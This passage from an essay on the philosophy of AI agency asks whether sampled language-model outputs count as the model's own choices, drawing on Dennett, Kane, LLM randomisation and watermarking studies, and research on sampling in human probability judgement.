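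In this model, chance affects which considerations come up, and the agent decides which to reject and how much weight to give the rest. Dennett thinks it would be "insane" to want chance to affect the choice after the agent has deliberated and identified the best option.

When a model samples a one-word answer, chance enters after the network has finished its calculation. If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%, and the draw produces "No", then on Dennett's account that "No" doesn't express the result of any deliberation, although the 70:30 split might.

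Chance can enter a reasoning trace in the right place, by affecting which considerations come up. In one run, the sampled words may mention that a stream keeps part of the ice thin, and in another they may not. The model then weighs whatever is in the trace. If it ends up giving one answer a probability of 99%, chance has mostly affected what it considered, as it did for Jones.

The model's checks of its own work are also sampled, so chance never disappears completely. Suppose the model drafts a false claim 9% of the time, its check rejects nine out of ten false drafts and no true ones, and it drafts again after each rejection. About 1% of its final answers are then false. Checking leaves far fewer errors, but each is more attributable to the AI because it passed the AI's own check.

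Dennett's account is most useful for rare continuations. He quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. If a model comes up with a step in a proof only once in a thousand attempts, but then tests the step and builds on it, the discovery can be the model's own even though the step is rare. But if a mathematician reads a thousand attempts and picks the good one, much of the credit for choosing it belongs to the mathematician.

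### Deciding to let chance decide

Another reply to the luck objection is that people sometimes choose to act at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern, so a good player picks between heads and tails at fixed odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If the player tosses a coin and then shows heads, heads is the player's own move, because the player chose to let chance decide.

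A sampler could make random choices for a language model. If a user asked for a coin toss, the model would have to give "heads" and "tails" equal logits for the draw to be fair. More generally, it would have to turn the odds it intended into token probabilities, which experiments show models do badly.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2 made essentially no difference. The models did no better when they had to work out the odds themselves. In one task, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. The five models given this task correctly concluded that they should answer A 40% of the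 time, but they answered B nearly every time.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that a model may commit to an answer in its reasoning trace before writing it. One token then has nearly all the probability, so the sampler can't restore the intended odds. They also measured the probabilities when they asked a model for a random digit without letting it reason first. OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the version trained only to predict text gave every digit between 5% and 14%. The later training that makes a model useful may therefore make it worse at acting randomly.

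Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 without getting the right distribution. They also told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting each one equally often. An attacker who knows the pattern should succeed 75% of the time, since the guard can inspect only one server at a time. The models inspected at least one server so rarely that the attacker's success rate rose to between 96.6% and 99.9%.

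Even a model that splits its choices evenly may not be choosing randomly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one condition, Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, so the model's choices split 50:50 overall.

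None of the models Foster tested reliably followed stated odds without help. All of them came close when given a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Most still played the game badly, because they had to work out which odds to use, which is harder than following given odds. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also tests the decision to randomise separately from the ability to do it, and reports that the decision depends on the model and the prompt.

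The results also vary with details unrelated to chance. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5's choices from 21 whole numbers were spread fairly evenly when the request was in English but collapsed completely when it was in Chinese.

Models can match stated odds more closely without a tool if they randomise in two steps. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model first writes a random string of characters, then applies a fixed rule to turn the string into a choice. For highly capable models, the results were close to the stated odds. The sampler still supplies most of the randomness, but the model uses it according to a plan.

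An ordinary sampled token is therefore not a mixed strategy, because nothing suggests that the model assigned "frozen" a 9% probability in order to say it 9% of the time. A model does have a mixed strategy if it reasons about the odds, gets a random number from a tool and follows its own rule. Even a very improbable choice can then be the model's own. If it planned to inspect a particular server once in a hundred rounds, that inspection is as much part of the plan as what it does in the other ninety-nine rounds.

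### Does the source of the noise matter?

When a model uses a random-number tool, the noise comes from a separate program, even further from the network than the sampler. Yet this is the clearest case in which a random outcome can be the AI's own choice. How the model uses the noise therefore seems to matter more than how close the source is to the network.

One might also require the noise to be truly undetermined. Most software uses pseudo-random numbers, which a formula calculates from a starting value. Dennett argues that his model of decision-making would work just as well with these, since it needs only considerations that arrive without a pattern. Kane would disagree about the choices that form a person's character, because he thinks those choices must be undetermined. A chatbot could meet that condition by getting its noise from radioactive decay. But the noise would still come from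 outside the network, and the word would have the same relation to the model's calculations as before, so it is hard to see why "frozen" would be any more the AI's own.

Watermarking is a practical test of replacing the noise. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary several marks of 0 or 1. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, where the higher mark wins each match. Someone with the key can later detect that a text contains unusually many tokens with high marks.

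Suppose a tournament has a single match, and "deep" has a mark of 1 while the other two words have 0. "Deep" wins if either of the two candidates is "deep", so its probability rises from 24% to 43%. If "deep" has 0 and the others have 1, it wins only if both candidates are "deep", so its probability falls to 6%. Averaged over all possible marks, its probability is still 24%.

Google tested the watermark on live traffic by comparing about 20 million Gemini replies with and without it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Ratings are a coarse measure, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark somewhat reduces the variety between replies. Still, users apparently found the replies just as good when a secret key helped to pick the words. If a reply without the watermark is the AI's own, there is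 little reason to think that a reply with it isn't, because Google didn't choose which words the key favors based on their meaning.

The source of the randomness does matter when someone selects it to get a particular result. A user who wants a screenshot of the chatbot calling the lake frozen can keep regenerating the reply, which takes about 11 attempts on average. An operator with an open-weight model could similarly search for a random seed that produces the sentence. The chatbot did produce the sentence, but a reader who sees only the screenshot will overestimate how often it does so. The person who searched for the sentence is responsible for that impression.

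### Attribution without blame

A word can express something about a speaker without making the speaker blameworthy. A three-year-old who says a guest's cooking is horrible is giving her own opinion, but most people wouldn't blame her for it. Blame usually also requires that the speaker understood what was wrong with the remark and could have held it back for that reason.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes asking ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married. The wording of its answers varied, but nearly all of them fitted the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish attributes that belief to the system because doing so predicts the general drift of its answers, though not their exact words. In one trial, the system answered Paris instead. On his approach, "Berdychiv" expresses something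 about the system that a stray "Paris" does not, even if the same sampler picked both.

Frankish denies that chatbots assert, advise or warn. He thinks they have no needs that communication could serve, so he describes them as making moves in a "chat game", with no aim beyond playing it. If he is right, a chatbot can say that a lake is frozen without advising anyone to walk on it, and we can't blame it for bad advice. Someone who thinks that chatbots do give advice would still have to show that they deserve blame for it.

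Kane's standard for responsibility is harder to meet. He holds that people who act from their existing character are ultimately responsible only if their own earlier choices helped to form it. A model's nearest equivalent to a character is its weights, which developers produce through training. By this standard, a model isn't ultimately responsible even for choosing "Paris" when that word has a 99.9% probability and chance plays almost no part. Reinforcement learning complicates this slightly, because the texts a model samples help to shape its later weights. But the developer decides which of those texts to reward, so the process is closer to upbringing than to the self-formation Kane has in mind.

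A chatbot's developer or operator can't use its randomness as an excuse in the same way. Suppose they know that the system calls an unfrozen lake frozen 9% of the time. If 100 people ask about the lake, the chance that none of them gets the false answer is less than 1 in 10,000. Although nobody could have known which users would get it, the developer or operator could have known that some almost certainly would, and could have lowered the rate or warned people before anyone tried to walk on the lake.

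## What sampling in human thought shows by comparison

People's answers vary by chance too. Someone who hears that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes may guess a total baking time of an hour today and 75 minutes next week, without having learned anything more about cakes. Some psychologists explain such variation with the sampling hypothesis, which holds that people draw a few examples from memory or imagination and judge from those, rather than calculating probabilities. If that is right, chance is a normal part of human thought, and we still treat the results as people's own judgements. That would count against the idea that a random draw is enough to stop a chatbot's words from being its own.

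### Judging from a few examples

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) illustrates the hypothesis with a coconut shy, a stall at an English village fair where players throw balls at coconuts on sticks. A player can estimate her chance of knocking one off by recalling earlier throws or imagining new ones. If three out of ten imagined throws succeed, she can put her chance at about 30%.

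Bayesian theories hold that the brain combines earlier expectations with new evidence as probability theory requires. They have explained perception, movement and language well, yet people do badly on simple questions about probability. To account for this, *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (Sanborn and Chater, 2016) proposes that the brain draws samples without representing or calculating the probabilities themselves. An endless series of samples would give the right answers, but a short one leads to errors. In *Probabilistic biases meet the Bayesian brain*, Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020) hope to explain several familiar biases this way, including people's tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind.

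In one older experiment, people estimated how many words of certain kinds appear in four pages of a novel. They gave higher numbers for seven-letter words ending in "ing" than for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, so people find more of them when they search their memory.

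### Why one sample can be enough

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people often rely on only one or a few samples. When researchers asked people to predict baking times, the median answer was close to the best prediction possible from real baking times. But individual answers varied widely, and people gave each duration roughly in proportion to its probability. If everyone had worked out the best prediction, the answers would have clustered around it.

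In another task, participants learned to sort objects into two groups and then sorted seven new ones. On average, their choices matched a calculation that weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person seemed to pick one or a few rules and apply them to all seven objects.

Vul and colleagues argue that using so few samples can be the best policy when thinking takes time. Suppose one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right. A person draws mental samples, each of which favours that answer 70% of the time, and gives whichever answer comes up most often. With one sample, she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The table assumes that each sample takes one second and that acting on the answer takes another 4 or 60 seconds.

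| Samples per decision | Right answers | Right per hour, 4-second action | Right per hour, 60-second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 418 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 316 | 35.1 |
| 5 | 63% | 254 | 35.2 |
| 101 | 70% | 24 | 15.7 |

One sample is clearly best for quick actions. Five samples are best for slow actions, but they produce less than 3% more right answers per hour than one. The argument doesn't apply to important one-off decisions, such as whether to walk onto a frozen lake, where a mistake would be far worse than spending a few more seconds thinking.

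Mozer, Pashler and Homaei explained the baking-time results differently, with a simple rule of thumb that assumes each person has access to only a small sample of cases. They also argued that a person who needed 20 samples would still be roughly Bayesian, while one who used two would be doing something different in kind. The dispute is partly about what to call Bayesian and partly about where chance comes in. If a person remembers only two cakes, her guess depends on which cakes she happened to see, and her thinking need not involve chance. She would then tend to repeat her mistakes when asked again. Vul and colleagues cite studies in which several guesses by the same person had independent errors, which suggests that people draw new samples each time.

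### How small samples make probabilities inconsistent

A player who imagines one throw and sees it succeed shouldn't conclude that she will always succeed. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater therefore propose that people combine their samples with a general expectation that pulls every estimate towards 50%:

estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of mental samples, and β is the strength of the general expectation. Suppose β is 1 and the player imagines a single throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off. She then estimates a probability of 2/3 for hitting it, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. Each estimate sensibly allows for the small sample, but the three are inconsistent, because the first should equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.

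If the person's internal model gives an event probability p, her average estimate over many occasions is

average estimate = p × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

This can produce the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. Suppose a person's internal model gives a 5% probability that a lake is frozen and 4% that it is both frozen and covered in snow. With β = 1 and ten samples, her average estimate for "frozen" is 12.5%. Checking two conditions takes longer, so she may draw only four samples for "frozen and covered in snow". Her average estimate is then 19%, higher than for "frozen" alone, although her internal model is consistent.

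A rival theory, probability theory plus noise, assumes instead that people misremember a success as a failure, or the reverse, with probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × p + d. This is the same formula as before if d equals β/(N + 2β), or 1/12 for the ten samples in the lake example. Average estimates for simple and combined events therefore can't show whether people are sensibly cautious or have faulty memories. The theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In two experiments on these, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater found that their model fitted average judgements better. Which theory better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the number of samples assumed.

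Another rival to the Bayesian sampler uses mathematics from quantum theory and assumes that thinking about one event changes the mental state in which a person judges the next. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a test in which Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probabilities each about the 2020 presidential election. A quantum model consistently predicted the answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. Since the quantum model also assumes that people draw samples, the result is evidence more against the Bayesian sampler's formula than against sampling in general.

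Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, objects more broadly that there is no evidence that brains are actual Bayesian machines, and that researchers use the term "Bayesian brain" without defining it. A formula can fit people's answers even if nothing in the brain works that way. The sampling hypothesis is a serious explanation of human judgement, but it has not been established as a description of how the brain works.

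### Do language models show the same pattern?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and asked separately about each event and several combinations. Two of their checks were

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

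P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Both checks equal zero for consistent probabilities. If every estimate moves towards 50% as the Bayesian sampler predicts, the constant that the model adds to each estimate cancels in the first check, because that check adds two estimates and subtracts two. The second check adds two and subtracts one, so one constant remains. With ten samples and β = 1, that constant is about 8 percentage points.

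The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do, and the larger models deviated less. When the researchers repeated a question five times at a temperature of 1, the answers varied most for events with an average estimate near 50%, as people's answers also do.

This evidence doesn't show that language models draw mental samples. A system that answered "50%" to every question would score zero on the first check and 50 points on the second, so the checks show that answers are pulled towards 50% but not why. The pattern of variation is weak evidence too, because answers between 0% and 100% can't vary much if their average is close to either end.

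Zhu and Griffiths suggest that predicting the next word is a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the network averages over the hidden facts that could lie behind a prompt. They concede that one assumption of this argument may not strictly hold for tokens. Even if the argument is right, the network does this averaging before the decoder picks anything. Their models answered with a bare number, so the decoder chose only how to write that number. If the models drew samples like the imagined throws, they did so before decoding.

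Newer models fit the human pattern less well. Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a temperature of 1 and asked it the questions about the 2020 election 553 times, each time describing a real participant for it to imitate.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgements with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap from 100% when adding the two candidates' chances in a state | 25 points | 0.004 points |
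| Correlation between "and" errors and "or" errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 was much more consistent than people, and its remaining errors followed a different pattern. People who made many "and" errors were no more likely than others to make many "or" errors, while in GPT-5 the two were almost perfectly correlated. The near-zero gap in the third row is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers. Once it had put Trump's chance of winning Ohio at 60%, it could subtract that from 100% to get Biden's. *OptimismBench* (2026) also found few conjunction errors in five recent models, at rates between 0% and 10%.

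Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent with each other, asking each question in a separate conversation so that the models couldn't copy earlier answers. Suppose a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and its report is true 90% of the time if it is careful and 50% if it isn't. The chance that the report is true should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. Potash asked the models for both the component probabilities and the overall probability, then compared the overall answer with the one the components implied. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

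Other models were less consistent, but not all in the same direction. For claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give a higher probability when asked directly than their other answers implied, which would fit the conjunction fallacy. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give a lower one. This difference weakens Zhu and Griffiths's suggestion that human-like inconsistency is inherent in models that predict one token after another.

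People also disagree with each other in ways that models don't reproduce. *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* (2026) compared eight reasoning models with 25 to 30 people on each of 210 everyday inferences. The models consistently failed to match the spread of the human answers. Sampling can vary a model's replies without reproducing the range of answers found in a group of people.

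A model may also contain more consistent probabilities than its answers give. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked the small model Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of dice rolls and their opposites, such as rolling a 5 and rolling anything else. They also trained a separate program on the network's internal numbers, taken just before it computes the logits. On new questions, the model's two stated probabilities missed a total of 100% by an average of 14 percentage points, while the program's missed by 4.

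This doesn't mean Gemma had consistent beliefs that differed from what it stated. The training method was designed to make the two probabilities add up to 100%, and without that constraint the gap was 35 points. Dividing each stated probability by the pair's total reduced the gap to 0.2 points without any access to the network. Neither method made the probabilities clearly more accurate.

### A human counterpart of temperature

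Decision researchers often describe people's choices with the same softmax formula that a decoder uses, replacing each token's logit with the value a person gives an option. If one route to work is worth 2 to a commuter and another is worth 1, she takes the better route 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The researcher observes many of a person's choices and finds the T that fits them best, which serves as that person's noise level. Vul and colleagues note that many models of learning use this formula or a similar rule to connect an ideal calculation with what people do.

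The fitted number doesn't directly measure randomness. A person chooses each route with the same probability whether the routes are worth 4 and 2 with T = 2, or 2 and 1 with T = 1. Someone who picks the better route more reliably may therefore choose less randomly or care more about the difference between the routes. A language model has the same ambiguity, since doubling the weights in its last layer has the same effect as halving its temperature.

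The number of mental samples a person draws can also act like a temperature. If each sample has a 70% chance of favouring an answer, she will give that answer 70% of the time when she draws one sample, and 84% when she draws five and goes with the majority. Halving a language model's temperature also raises an answer's probability from 70% to 84%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater cite experiments in which people chose the likelier option more often when the rewards were larger, and they suggest that people draw more samples when more is at stake. If so, people partly control their own noise by deciding how long to think, and this control is more like a developer's effort setting than like temperature.

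In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, controls the randomness of people's choices, as T does in the formula. If he is right, a drug that acts on noradrenaline could make a commuter take the worse route more often without changing what she knows about the roads or how much she values a short journey. We would still say she chose the route, but if a doctor had given her the drug without telling her, we would hold the doctor partly responsible, much as an operator who raises a chatbot's temperature is partly responsible for its extra mistakes.

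### How far the comparison goes

The human case is good evidence that we credit people with choices even when those choices are noisy. A person who guesses that a cake will take 75 minutes has made that guess, even if she would have said an hour on another day. Philosophers who press the luck objection can reply that we are too generous to people as well, so the comparison shows how we treat people but not that we are right to treat them that way. It also doesn't support crediting people with their noisy choices while refusing to credit machines with theirs just because of the noise.

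However, people do most of their sampling before they speak. The player at the coconut shy can imagine ten throws, dismiss one as unrealistic, and say only "about 30%". In a chatbot's ordinary reply, each token becomes part of the text as soon as the decoder draws it. The model can correct itself later in the reply, but it can't try out a word in private first. People sometimes speak this way too, as when they blurt out an answer, and we are more willing to let them take it back. A reasoning trace is more like silent thought because the model can reject a sampled idea before it writes the answer.

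People also sample larger units than tokens. An imagined throw is a complete event, and a sorting rule is a complete hypothesis that a person can apply to seven objects in a row. A token may be only part of a word, such as the "fro" in "frozen", and even a whole word is often only one way of phrasing a claim.

A complete reasoning trace therefore resembles a mental sample more closely than a token does. If a model works through the lake question in ten separate runs and the operator's software reports the majority answer, the procedure resembles the player's ten imagined throws. But the software compares the samples for the model, whereas the player compares her own.

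Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites studies in which averaging several guesses made by one person at different times improved accuracy. Asking a model for several guesses in a single reply doesn't have the same effect, because each guess becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next. In one example, a model had to judge how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.9%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for one number. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking models to attach a weight to each estimate worsened their answers to probability calculations by an average of 2.75 percentage points.

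People and chatbots also differ in who controls the noise. Nobody else normally sets a person's noise level, and secretly changing it with drugs is a serious wrong. Someone else chooses a chatbot's temperature, whether the operator, the developer or the programmer who picked the default. Experimental models that set their own temperature are closer to people in this respect, although someone still trained them to do it.

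A supporter of the view that the decoder is part of the AI can point out that whatever selects one answer from a person's range of possible answers is part of that person. We have good reason to count it as part of the person because it grows with the rest of the brain and nobody can replace it between two sentences. An operator running a downloaded model can replace its decoder between two sentences, so someone who places the decoder outside the AI can still accept everything the sampling hypothesis says about people.
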